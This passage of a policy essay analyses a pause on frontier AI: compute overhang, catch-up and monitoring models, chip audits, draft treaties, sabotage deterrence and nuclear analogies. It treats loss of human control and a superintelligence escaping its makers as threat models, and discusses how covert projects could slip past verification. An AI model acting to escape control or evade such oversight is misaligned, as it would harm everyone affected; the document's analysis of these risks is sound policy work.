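Opponents of the overhang argument also argue that the last stretch before dangerous AI might have taken only a year or two without a pause. If companies need just as long to use up the overhang, safety researchers lose no time with advanced systems and gain the length of the pause. The overhang does harm only if companies can use it much faster than they would otherwise have advanced.

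### How a pause would end

All these calculations assume that companies face no restrictions once the pause ends. Stein-Perlman argues that an overhang speeds up progress only if the restrictions end suddenly or companies find a way around them. He suggests a limit on training compute that rises gradually, or rules that allow a larger training run only after safety checks.

If regulators could hold progress to one and a half times its normal speed, 24 months of stored progress would take four years to use up. Regulators would find it hard to measure progress so exactly, but they could limit the compute a company uses for research. In Gan's model, the company normally uses half its compute to develop more capable AI. If its total compute quadruples during a year's pause, it can match its old pace of research with one eighth of the new total. Limiting research to that share would prevent a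 rebound and leave the rest for customers or safety research.

Gradual release works only as long as the rules last. A court could strike them down, or a new government could repeal them. A country might also abandon a pause in alarm if it discovered that a rival had secretly moved ahead. Companies would then suddenly get their computing power back, when governments were least likely to insist on caution. An overhang is therefore most dangerous after a pause collapses, and proponents of a pause have more reason to worry about a collapse than about the planned end.

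### The search for precedents

AI Impacts looked for the same pattern in other technologies: a clear upward trend, then a halt, then rapid growth back to the old trend. A case counted as an overhang only if something outside the technology caused the halt and better inputs caused the later growth. AI Impacts used several hundred graphs from two sources: the Performance Curve Database, which has 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of technologies over time, and 21 case studies from an earlier project on sudden technological change. It also considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

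The closest match was the land speed record. It rose steadily until 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work. Nobody set a new record until 1947, and there was no major progress until 1963. Meanwhile, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft, but private buyers could get them easily only after 1958. A jet-powered car took the record in 1963, and speeds rose very quickly for two years but did not quite return to the old trend before progress stopped again.

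Optical cables and particle accelerators also improved in bursts, but their progress paused because engineers had reached the limits of one design and needed time to develop another. Alcohol in the United States seemed a more promising case, since the government banned it from 1920 to 1933 while industrial methods improved. But AI Impacts could not find comparable production costs from before and after Prohibition. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which gives no sign of a sudden fall in cost.

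The study concludes that AI progress would more likely resume at a similar or slower rate, if a government lifted the ban at all. One reason is that temporary bans often turn into permanent rules. In 1974 American scientists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. After a conference at Asilomar in California the next year, strict guidelines replaced the ban, and the rules are still tighter than before 1974.

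This is useful evidence against treating a jump as the normal result of a pause. It is weaker evidence about how large a jump in AI could be, because very few technologies have been interrupted in a way that tests this. In a fair test, a technology is stopped for reasons unrelated to its own problems, its main input keeps improving, and the restriction is then lifted. If only a handful of the graphs show such a case, one partial rebound among them is not so rare.

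Cars built for the land speed record were a tiny part of the market for jet engines, so the halt in record attempts did not slow the engines' development. Training frontier systems is a much larger part of the market for AI chips, so a pause should slow chip development and reduce the overhang. That effect would weaken as companies needed more chips for inference. On the other hand, record attempts had small budgets and little economic or military value. AI companies would have far more money to exploit an improvement quickly, and probably would not wait five years after the chips became available.

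Nobody has yet measured whether pausing AI development leads to a later jump. In August 2026 OpenAI said it had stopped some of the training of its newest systems for two weeks. Its rival Anthropic said it had suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. If compute doubles every six months, it grows by only about 5 per cent in two weeks. New AI systems differ from their predecessors in so many ways that nobody could pick out an effect of that size. Both companies also continued other work, and their competitors did not stop. The speed of progress after these pauses would therefore not show whether they had caused a jump or whether a long pause would be safe.

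### A model in which faster catch-up lowers risk

Gan's model starts when a company has an AI that can do all its software engineering, and ends when the company has one that is better than top human experts at virtually every intellectual task. The company divides its compute among customers, research on more capable AI, and safety research. Its total compute doubles every six months, with or without a pause. With four times the research compute, research goes twice as fast. Better AI also speeds up research, tenfold by the end. Without a pause, the process takes 18 months.

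In the model, catastrophe means an irreversible loss of human control over AI, and the risk comes from two sources. Each month the company operates a system adds some risk, and more capable systems add more. Building a more capable system adds a separate risk that depends on the size of the advance, not on how long it takes. The risks from both sources add up to the cumulative hazard H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the main scenario, that probability is 75 per cent without a pause, so H is about 1.386. Half of this comes from operating the systems and half from the advances.

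To see what the overhang does by itself, suppose that safety research achieves nothing. The company pauses for 12 months at the very start and then goes back to using half its compute for research:

- **During the pause**, the company operates its first system, which has a hazard of 0.00235 a month. Twelve months add 0.0282.
- **After the pause**, the company has four times as much compute, so its research begins at twice the speed it would have had at that level. By the end it is still about 1.35 times as fast. Development takes about 11 months instead of 18, and the company spends less time with each dangerous system. This saves 0.201.
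- **Overall**, the cumulative hazard falls by 0.173, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75 to about 70 per cent.

In this model, the overhang makes the pause safer. If compute did not grow during the pause, the company could not expect faster progress afterwards, and a pause in which it learned nothing would only add the 0.0282.

A similar pause that began after month 12.8 would raise the total risk, because the company would spend the year with a much more dangerous system. Bostrom nevertheless prefers a late pause in many cases, after a company has built human-level AI but before it deploys it widely, because he expects safety research to advance very quickly for weeks or months once researchers have the actual system, and then more slowly. His view is compatible with the calculation above, which assumes that safety research achieves nothing.

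When safety research works, it can easily matter more than the overhang. In Gan's main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start, with research compute moved to safety and the old pace restored afterwards, lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. The 15 per cent figure depends on how much protection a month of research provides, which nobody has measured. Gan chose a value to match the AI Futures Project's judgement that a regime of safety assessments could cut the risk to around 40 per cent. The 75 per cent and the 18 months also come from the AI Futures Project, which offered them only as an example. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give much lower median risks, of 5 to 10 per cent.

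Different starting numbers would change the size of the benefit from the overhang, but whether there is any benefit depends on the model's assumption that an advance is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a month. People who worry about an overhang believe a fast advance is more dangerous because nobody has time to notice problems and correct them. Gan acknowledges that catching up quickly could add risk if risk rises more than in proportion to speed.

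A modest change would reverse the result. The advances account for 0.693 of the cumulative hazard, so the saving of 0.173 would disappear if faster progress made them 25 per cent more dangerous. After the pause, the company moves at least 1.35 times as fast as it otherwise would at every level. If the danger of each advance rose in proportion to speed, it would rise by at least 35 per cent, adding at least 0.24 to the cumulative hazard. The same 12-month pause would then make a catastrophe more likely, unless safety research made up the difference or the company had to resume more slowly.

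## Secret advances during an AI pause and the time left to answer them

During a pause, a government could secretly train more capable AI while its rivals kept to the agreement. The rivals would have to find out and respond before it got too far ahead. This is closer to Schelling's fear about a world without nuclear weapons than a rebound after the pause is, because the danger comes from one side gaining a lead. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, a preprint from November 2026, Gan extends his model of a single company to two rival countries and calculates how much time the rivals would have. The results come from a scenario with chosen inputs, and Gan says that assessing them would take measurements nobody has yet made.

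### Catching up with a rival that has stopped

Gan describes a leader that is six months ahead of its follower. The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, or learning from the leader's discoveries. If the leader stops, the follower has less left to learn from it as the gap narrows, so the follower slows down.

Suppose the follower is six steps behind and moves one step a month, with 0.8 of a step coming from diffusion and 0.2 from its own research. If the leader halts, the follower takes about 12 months to catch up, rather than the six its initial speed would imply, because diffusion slows as the gap narrows. With three steps to go, diffusion adds only 0.4 of a step a month, and at the end the follower has only its own 0.2. Gan's full model also gives 12 months, because he set it up to match an estimate by the AI Futures Project. In that model the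 follower initially gets 81 per cent of its progress from diffusion, a share he inferred rather than measured.

If both countries pause and the follower breaks out after two years, it is still six steps behind, but both countries have kept installing chips. At the growth rate in Gan's earlier model, the follower has 16 times as much compute as before, which makes its own research four times as fast. In the simple example, this research contributes 0.8 of a step a month instead of 0.2, and catching up takes about five months, compared with 5.74 months in Gan's model. The gap between the two countries' best AI systems would look the same as it did two years earlier, although the leader had lost more than half of its time to respond.

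In Gan's model, the response window is this catch-up time minus the time the leader needs to restart its own programme. The window opens when the secret work begins, so part of it has passed by the time inspectors discover anything. A fixed deadline for detecting breaches could become too slow later in a pause. A one-year deadline might be enough for a breach that begins on the first day. If a breach began a year into the pause and inspectors found it after ten months, they would have met the deadline, but the follower would already have caught up at 8.61 months.

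### Paying for enough monitoring

Gan then asks how good the monitoring must be to deter a breakout. In his example, each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If only one advances, it gets 3.2 and the other gets 0.6. If inspectors catch a cheat in time, the other country restarts its programme and both end up with 1.0. If p is the chance of catching a cheat in time, cheating yields 3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p on average, or 3.2 − 2.2p. This is less than the 2.5 from a mutual pause when p is above about 32 per cent.

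Deterrence in this sense is much easier to achieve than guaranteed detection, but it offers limited protection. If inspectors were barely good enough to deter a rational government, a government that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three.

As the response window shrinks, inspectors have to work faster to keep the same 32 per cent chance. Faster monitoring costs each country more. The table shows what happens if both countries comply until a given month and the follower then considers breaking out.

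| Month of the pause | Catch-up time in months | Detection rate needed, per month | Value of cooperating after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At the start, inspectors would expose a continuing breach after an average of 31 months. By month 24, they would need to expose it within an average of 15 months. Racing is worth 1.0 to each country, more than a pause is worth at month 24 after paying for that monitoring, so both would rather race. The two options are worth the same at month 18.9, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. Until then, voluntary cooperation is supportable in Gan's terms.

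Other inputs give very different dates:

| Change to the example | Cooperation is supportable until |
|---|---|
| None | Month 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never supportable |
| Restarting takes two months | Month 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | Month 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never supportable |

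Matched safety research helps by making cooperation safer, which gives each country more to lose by cheating and makes it willing to pay more for monitoring. With monitoring at half the normal price, the limit is set by the end of the pause. Gan's pause lasts 36 months, and a country that cheated after month 31.8 would not have time to catch up before everyone restarted. A follower with as much compute as the leader needs only 4.4 months to catch up even at the start, so an agreement is possible with half-price monitoring but not at the normal price.

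Enough monitoring also makes complying the better choice for each country if the other complies, whereas without it each does better by advancing whatever the other does. Racing is still better if the other races, so the countries are in the same assurance game as the two disarmed governments. Gan notes that mutual racing remains a possible outcome even under a well-monitored agreement.

### How far to trust the clock

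The finding that the window shrinks is more solid than any of the dates. It holds whenever compute keeps growing and more compute speeds up the follower's research. The dates also depend on how much each government values control over advanced AI, and Gan says the values he chose are not based on evidence.

The results also depend on how much a lead is worth. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the frozen leader, but the leader still reaches the final milestone first, at month 39.6, if it waits for the scheduled restart and then advances at full speed. Cheating therefore benefits the follower only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself. Schelling's argument required a similar assumption about the first few nuclear weapons, and the evidence for it was weak.

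The threat to restart may also be hard to believe, as Peter Wilson thought it would be for warhead production. In Gan's main example, a country that discovers cheating restarts because racing gives it a payoff of 1.0 and waiting gives it 0.6. But those payoffs imply a much safer race than the one in his underlying scenario, where racing from the start carries an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe. At that level of risk, the leader would rather fall behind than race, so no amount of monitoring can deter the follower. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and the agreement can then be sustained until month 10.4. In a milder scenario, where a race carries a 28 per cent risk, the threat is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth so little that the agreement can be sustained only until month 0.1.

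### What chip counts and audits can show

Gan treats monitoring as something governments can buy at a fixed price, but does not say how they would do it. Most proposals for monitoring start with computing power. *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief from the United Nations' scientific advisers, describes computing power as one of the most promising areas for verification, partly because frontier developers cannot do without it. The chips are also expensive and specialised, and only a few factories make them.

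*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) surveys ways to verify compliance. Inspectors could immediately start visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to check that none leave. New chips might later report their own location, though engineers would first have to make them much harder to tamper with. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory is more reliable than searching for secret data centres.

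Inspectors can count the chips at each site and compare the total with factory and sales records to find how many are missing, much as nuclear inspectors compare a state's plutonium with its production records. But a count cannot show what the chips are doing, and a pause would allow people to keep using existing AI systems, which takes many chips.

Auditors would also need to account for how the chips are used. Suppose a data centre has 10,000 chips, which can do 7.2 million chip-hours of work in a 30-day month. If auditors can confirm what the chips did for 95 per cent of that time, 360,000 chip-hours remain unexplained. That is too little for a forbidden training run that needs 500,000 chip-hours, but enough for one that needs 300,000. Better training methods reduce the number needed, so confirming 95 per cent might be enough one year but not the next.

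Auditors might confirm what a chip did by repeating a sample of the declared work and checking whether they get the same result. The owner would not want to hand over its software, so the checks would have to run in a computing centre that both sides trusted to keep secrets, which is hard to build. Inspectors could instead limit how much data passes between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to answer customers but too little for the groups to train a system together efficiently. This needs less access to secrets and only small changes to existing equipment. Most of the other methods in the survey would need years of research first.

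Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, also thinks that some approaches are workable, and that research now could make them cheaper and less threatening to security. Harack lists two problems that also arise in nuclear inspection: openness can conflict with security, and it is harder to prove that something is not happening than that it is. Auditing a data centre cannot rule out an undeclared one elsewhere. Nor can an audit detect a better training method that exists only in a researcher's head, so governments would have to rely on interviews and whistle-blowers to learn of it.

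### A treaty with limits on chips and research

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit whose researchers think AI companies are not on track to make superintelligence safe, has drafted a treaty to control both chips and ideas. Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at every mental task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

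The draft bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in total and requires approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. Some existing systems took more than the upper limit to train. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese system, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using such systems but could not train new ones on that scale.

Nobody would be allowed to keep more than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or the equivalent, together outside monitored sites. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second at best, so 16 running at half that speed would take about four years to reach the upper limit.

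However, a fixed limit allows more capable models as training methods improve. If methods improved threefold a year, a run at the limit after four years would be equivalent to one 81 times as large using today's methods. The draft therefore also bans research that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. In Gan's terms, the ban would slow a follower's own research and leave the follower with less to learn from the leader, so the response window would close more slowly. The ban would also require governments to police what scientists study, which is far more intrusive than counting chips.

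Scher and colleagues expect that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in only about six months. Gan's follower is also six months behind but needs a year to catch up, because diffusion fades. Scher and colleagues think an agreement between the two countries that nobody enforced elsewhere might last a couple of years before another country caught up. They admit that their proposed treaty would mean giving up useful AI and the American lead, might expose secrets, and does not yet have the political support it needs. They believe it would work technically if governments adopted it today, but warn that further progress in AI could make it less effective.

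### Plan A and the chips nobody finds

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published Plan A, a long scenario in which the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause AI development in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. The project's *AI 2040* describes the scenario as "a recommendation, not a prediction".

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who helped with the scenario, describes how the two countries would police each other. They would jointly control the supply of new chips, trace existing ones and move them to licensed data centres that both could audit. Plan A assumes that they could find 98.5 per cent of existing chips and that each country would do its best to cheat with the remaining 1.5 per cent. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of that size would need more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.

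That seems much safer than Gan's 12 months, although his follower is hardly better equipped. The follower's own research goes about as fast as 1.7 per cent of the leader's compute would allow. But it only has to pass a rival that has stopped six months ahead, which is a shorter distance, and it learns most of what it needs from that rival. How long a hidden project would take therefore depends heavily on how much it could learn from everyone else. In Gan's model, halving diffusion lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9, while cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5.

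Plan A would slow the improvement of training methods but make research transparent, so that nobody could hide a dangerous discovery. In the comments on the AI Futures Project's announcement, a critic wanted governments to restrict publication instead, fearing that researchers would discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. Another commenter objected that if the American and Chinese governments both knew such a method, each could use it secretly. Restricting publication might keep the method from everyone else but give the two main rivals more reason to suspect each other.

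The Plan A team is not confident about its estimate. *Additional research for Plan A* reports "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects, on which the team's members had different intuitions. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, objects that each country would still have to trust the other's original declarations, the monitoring equipment and whoever settled disputes. He adds that, by the project's own account, many essential systems do not exist yet.

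Plan A also lets the supply of chips keep growing, which shortens the response window in Gan's model. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* reports an objection by Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, that this adds to the "dry tinder" described earlier. The team replies that a version of Plan A could limit compute instead of training methods, which would be easier to enforce. Without growth in compute, Gan's catch-up time would start at more than 12 months and would not shrink during the pause. With growth, a five-year pause is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in his main example, although he models a pause at a lower level of capability. Governments would have to find cheaper monitoring or some other way to make cheating less attractive.

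### Threatening sabotage

Cheating is less attractive if rivals can destroy what the cheat has built. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, says that each country could destroy the other's compute under the plan if it were willing to lose its own, but that the plan offers much less on how the two would make decisions together. In "Superintelligence Strategy" (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang build their proposal around threats of this kind and call it "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. If a country made a bid for AI dominance, its rivals would sabotage the project, covertly at first and by physical attack if necessary. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, defend the idea by arguing that no superpower would do nothing while a rival turned a lead in AI into an insurmountable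 advantage.

If sabotage worked reliably, it could keep cooperation supportable for longer in Gan's model. If it cut the payoff for a country caught cheating from 1.0 to 0, a 22 per cent chance of detection would be enough to deter cheating, and cooperation would still be supportable at month 24. But this assumes that the attack succeeds, does not start a war and hits only real cheats. Gan's model also assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm. If each of the two countries has a 2 per cent chance each year of wrongly concluding that the other has cheated, the chance of at least one such mistake during a five-year pause is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18 per cent. Unlike restarting research, bombing a data centre because of such a mistake could not be reversed.

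Michael Mazarr, who proposed virtual nuclear arsenals in the 1990s, is among the critics. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he doubts that the United States or China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know exactly when to strike, because AI improves in many small steps. A country that expected an attack would also have a reason to speed up its AI development, since a sufficiently advanced system might let it prevent the attack. Schelling expected the same urge to preempt in a world without nuclear weapons, though there it concerned weapons plants rather than data centres. *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) had earlier warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

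Mazarr also thinks the comparison with mutual assured destruction is backwards, because Cold War deterrence relied on forces that could survive an attack, whereas MAIM requires each side's AI to remain vulnerable to attack. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) similarly says stability requires each side to be able to see and sabotage what the other is doing. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that progress towards superintelligence is harder to observe than supporters of MAIM acknowledge. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that better security could also make covert sabotage impossible. Only the threat of missiles would then remain, and a country would have to choose between accepting a rival's breakout and starting a war.

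Mazarr proposes that the United States and China promise not to attack each other's AI projects, watch each other closely, and make their own systems able to survive an attack. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also draws on the Cold War for ways to make AI infrastructure more resilient. A country that could not cripple its rival's AI would gain little by striking first.

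But Mazarr's suggestions include hiding and dispersing AI facilities, which would make a pause much harder to verify. MIRI's draft and Plan A both depend on gathering chips in a limited number of known sites so that inspectors can count them, which also makes the chips easier for an enemy to find. In 1997 Mazarr was unsure whether anyone could solve the same problem for virtual arsenals. A promise not to attack declared sites, like the one between India and Pakistan, would give each side less reason to hide its chips if it expected the promise to hold in a crisis.

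## Where the comparison between nuclear rearmament and AI overhang fails

Abolishing nuclear weapons and pausing frontier AI would leave governments with some of the same worries. Engineers would keep their knowledge, inspectors might miss some cheating, and a government that suspected a rival might prefer to move early rather than come second. Some strategists, including Mazarr and Ford, have worked on both problems. *Thinking about Strategy in an Artificial Superintelligence Arms Race* (Ford and Wiener, 2025), which discusses the AI race, appeared 15 years after Ford's study of weaponless deterrence.

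The assurance game describes both cases, but the numbers may differ greatly between them. Few authors have compared an AI pause with a disarmed world rather than with the Cold War, so much of the comparison rests on inference.

### What nuclear inspection suggests about AI

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) examines how governments might check compliance with rules on training runs that need thousands of specialised chips. In both nuclear arms control and AI, equipment that could be used to break an agreement also has legitimate uses, and inspectors have to work close to secrets.

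Baker went through the likely objections to AI inspections and found that governments had overcome obstacles at least as difficult in the nuclear case. For example, data centre owners may not want to reveal where their facilities are, but nearly all states have told the IAEA where their nuclear plants are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker calls the conclusion "qualified optimism" because it depends on engineers developing an affordable way to check chips without exposing their owners' data and software, and on governments setting up a limited inspection system early and strengthening it later. The IAEA's first inspection system covered only research reactors.

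According to Baker, the strongest nuclear inspection systems have had no known major failures, although weaker ones repeatedly missed secret plants. But none of these agreements eliminated a nuclear power's entire arsenal. Under START I, a 1991 treaty on long-range weapons, either side could suspend nearly all inspection while it dispersed its forces in a crisis. Both sides could tolerate this because they still had thousands of warheads. Baker does not say so, but this record seems more relevant to an AI pause than to complete nuclear disarmament, since a pause also leaves each side with what it already has. A similar clause in an AI treaty would still be risky, because a suspension of several months could use up much of the time available to respond.

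Other differences make AI harder to inspect. Enrichment plants scatter tiny uranium particles that inspectors can detect, but AI training leaves no obvious equivalent. Inspectors might also have to judge software or a trained system, for which Baker finds no nuclear precedent. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that trained experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards, but no method of examining an AI system yet gives results that all AI experts would accept. On the other hand, far fewer companies can make advanced chips than can process uranium. A pause may therefore be about as easy to check as nuclear limits if it restricts large numbers of chips, but harder if it restricts research.

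### Keeping what each side already has

To reach zero nuclear weapons, governments would have to give up arms they rely on for survival. A pause on AI should be easier to accept and sustain because every country would keep the AI it has, and only systems nobody has built yet would be forbidden. A small violation might also meet Kahn's standard for a tolerable one, because a slightly better AI system might add little to what both sides already had. This would no longer hold if the better system could speed up AI research so much that a small lead soon became a large one.

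A nuclear power that came second in AI would still have its nuclear weapons, which should limit how much it could lose under a pause, as under the chemical weapons ban. It would not have this protection in a world without nuclear weapons.

This advantage disappears if advanced AI can defeat a nuclear arsenal. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House and RAND, considers whether artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all mental tasks) would fundamentally change the nuclear balance or mainly put destructive capabilities in more hands. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. If he is right, today's arsenals might protect the losing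 side for only a few years.

### Old skills and new discoveries

A former nuclear power that rearmed would know that its old design worked, even if it struggled to recover the skills to build it. An AI company trying to go beyond the frontier cannot be sure that its next idea will work, or how long it will take.

This uncertainty should discourage some governments from cheating. In the earlier example of a breakout for gain, a government kept the agreement only if its rivals had at least a 71 per cent chance of matching it in time. Suppose that its secret project also has an even chance of failing, and that failure leaves it as badly off as being matched. The government would then keep the agreement if its rivals had at least a 43 per cent chance of matching it. But a follower six months behind would not need new discoveries at first, because the leader has already shown what works.

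The uncertainty also makes it harder for rivals to prepare. Nuclear inspectors can estimate how many bombs a missing stock of plutonium would make. Rivals can't make a similar estimate of what a secret AI project could achieve with a given number of chips, because a better method might let the project do much more with them.

A breakout from zero nuclear weapons should become slower over time as old skills fade, unless governments keep virtual arsenals, while a breakout from an AI pause may become faster as chips and methods improve. In this respect, a pause is clearly harder to sustain than zero. Governments could slow the improvement by limiting chips and research, but they would have to keep enforcing those limits, whereas nuclear skills fade without government action.

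### A ban with an end date

Supporters of nuclear abolition want it to be permanent, while Plan A would lift its pause in 2040. MIRI's treaty has no fixed end date, but Scher and colleagues want to halt progress only until developers can build superintelligence safely. A temporary limit should be easier to accept than a permanent one, but it could lead to a rebound when it ends as planned. Nuclear abolition has no close counterpart to this risk, since nobody proposes to let everyone build nuclear weapons again on an agreed day.

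Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Impacts doubted that an AI overhang has a great historical analogue. Fissile material is a poor match for computing power because a disarmed world would have no reason to keep adding to its stock.

Setting an end date for an AI pause could also recreate the problem of 1914, when preparations for defence looked like preparations for attack. In a world without nuclear weapons, a new plant for making weapon cores would be an obvious warning. But as an AI pause neared its end date, every company would have a legitimate reason to buy chips and prepare training data, so inspectors would struggle to tell whether one of them intended to start early. This danger is an inference from the nuclear debate, and regulators could reduce it by limiting how fast companies may resume.

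### Copies and companies

Every nuclear weapon needs its own fissile material. A trained AI system is a set of files that its owner can copy, so the number of copies running depends on how many chips are available. The first country to rebuild a nuclear weapon would have only one, and might need months to make enough to disable a rival. A country that finished a forbidden AI system could immediately run it on every suitable chip it had. A breakout from an AI pause could therefore be more sudden than nuclear rearmament.

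Copying also makes a breakout harder to undo. Inspectors can take a warhead apart and store its plutonium, but they could never be sure they had found every copy of a file small enough to carry on a disk. Bombing the data centre where a company trained the system might not remove it either. However, a rival could steal a copy, which would take much less time than training its own system.

Private companies also complicate a pause. Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, describes two barely controlled AI races, one among a handful of companies and one between two superpowers. A government can stop its own companies by law, and their employees can probably report cheating more easily than soldiers guarding a weapons store. But a company might keep developing AI without its government's knowledge, and a foreign rival could not be sure whether the government had approved.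 Companies that lose money during a pause would also have reason to campaign against it, which would probably make political support harder to keep over many years.

### If the winner might lose control

Schelling worried that in a world without nuclear weapons, the first country to rearm would win. Its weapons might fail, but they would not act against it on their own. A superintelligent AI might escape its makers' control and harm them along with everyone else, so building it first could be as bad for them as losing the race.

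Whether this would restrain anyone is disputed. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argues that once a race is under way, even an enormous shared risk will not stop it. In his model, two countries compete to deploy AGI. Let π be the chance that the first to deploy keeps control, V the value of the prize, D the cost of a catastrophe, and I the cost of deployment. If the winner takes everything:

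- Deploying first is worth πV − (1 − π)D − I.
- Coming second is worth −(1 − π)D.

The catastrophe harms both countries equally, so it doesn't affect a government's comparison of the two. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, no matter how large D is.

Suppose π is 50 per cent, V is 50, D is 100 and I is 1. Deploying first is worth −26 and coming second −50, so a government that is certain its rival will deploy does better to go first. Tan calls this a "suicide region", in which competition leads governments to deploy even though they expect to lose by doing so. He contrasts it with nuclear deterrence, where both countries survive if neither attacks, so waiting is worth about 0 and a larger D makes a first strike less attractive.

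But a nuclear standoff between armed powers differs from a world without nuclear weapons. The first country to rearm in a disarmed world would face no immediate nuclear retaliation, and its own weapons would pose no risk comparable to losing control of an AI. That risk can make breaking out of an AI pause less attractive than rearming in a disarmed world, as long as the rival is not certain to break out too.

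The table shows how much this depends on π. It uses Tan's payoffs and the same invented values, and adds a third possibility, in which neither country deploys and both get 0. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. As before, a government does better to break out if the chance of its rival breaking out is above the tipping point.

| Chance of keeping control | Value of breaking out alone | Value of being left behind | Tipping point |
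|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −56 | −70 | 89% |
| 50% | −26 | −50 | 68% |
| 60% | −11 | −40 | 43% |
| 70% | 4 | −30 | None: breaking out is always better |
| 90% | 34 | −10 | None: breaking out is always better |

A government that thinks it has a 50 per cent chance of controlling the AI it builds would keep to the agreement even if it thought its rival would probably cheat. A government that puts the chance above about 67 per cent would break the agreement even if it was sure its rival would not. The agreement is then weaker than nuclear disarmament was in the earlier assurance game, where a government preferred to stay disarmed if its rival did.

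A larger catastrophe also favours restraint in this version. If D is 1,000 instead of 100 and the chance of control is 50 per cent, the tipping point rises from 68 to 98 per cent. This agrees with a model that Abraham, Kavner and Moon published in 2025. As Tan summarises it, restraint is stable when the harm from losing control is greater than the advantage of moving first. He explains that they studied governments that could still choose whether to race, whereas he studied a race that had already begun.

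Fear of losing control would help sustain a pause. But once a government became convinced that its rival had broken the pause and would finish building superintelligence, that fear would no longer give it a reason to wait. It could still try to stop the rival by bargaining or sabotage, options that Tan's model leaves out. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME article by proponents of MAIM, argues that a rival's superintelligence would be a threat whether or not the rival controlled it, so governments would have a reason to stop it.

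Governments may also disagree about who could keep control of AI. Suppose a government gives itself a 50 per cent chance of keeping control and its rival only 30 per cent. Its expected loss from being left behind rises from 50 to 70, and its tipping point falls from 68 to 54 per cent. Tan calls this added incentive a "saviour premium", and it grows with the size of the catastrophe. The people who take the danger most seriously may therefore be the most eager to reach AGI first, if they trust themselves more than their rivals. Zweibelson, writing for Marine Corps University Press, wants the "Free World" to win the race to AGI but accepts that existential risks would remain for any winner.

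Many people think control is more likely than not. Aschenbrenner, who favours an American lead, has called controlling superhuman AI an unsolved but solvable problem. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents from leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI outperformed people at every task. Most respondents therefore put the risk below 10 per cent. In the table, a government that agreed with that majority would break out unless it thought a catastrophe was at least nine times as bad as the prize was good. Scher and colleagues would count extinction as much worse than that, and would consider even a 10 per cent chance of it unacceptable.

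A cheat's chance of keeping control of its AI may be lower than these general estimates. In Tan's model, the chance of safe deployment rises with the time spent on safety research. A secret project rushing to finish before inspectors found it would have less time for that research. But the officials who had approved such a project might misjudge its safety.

The size of the prize is also in dispute. The Lowy Institute's *Nuclear fallacy* calls the winner's period of monopoly "near infinite", which would make coming second fatal. In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the essayist Gwern Branwen asks what a country would do with a lead of a year or two before its rivals caught up. The United States had a nuclear monopoly for four years and did not stop the Soviet programme. If the winner of an AI race did not use its AI to hold rivals back, they might catch up too, and V would then be much smaller.

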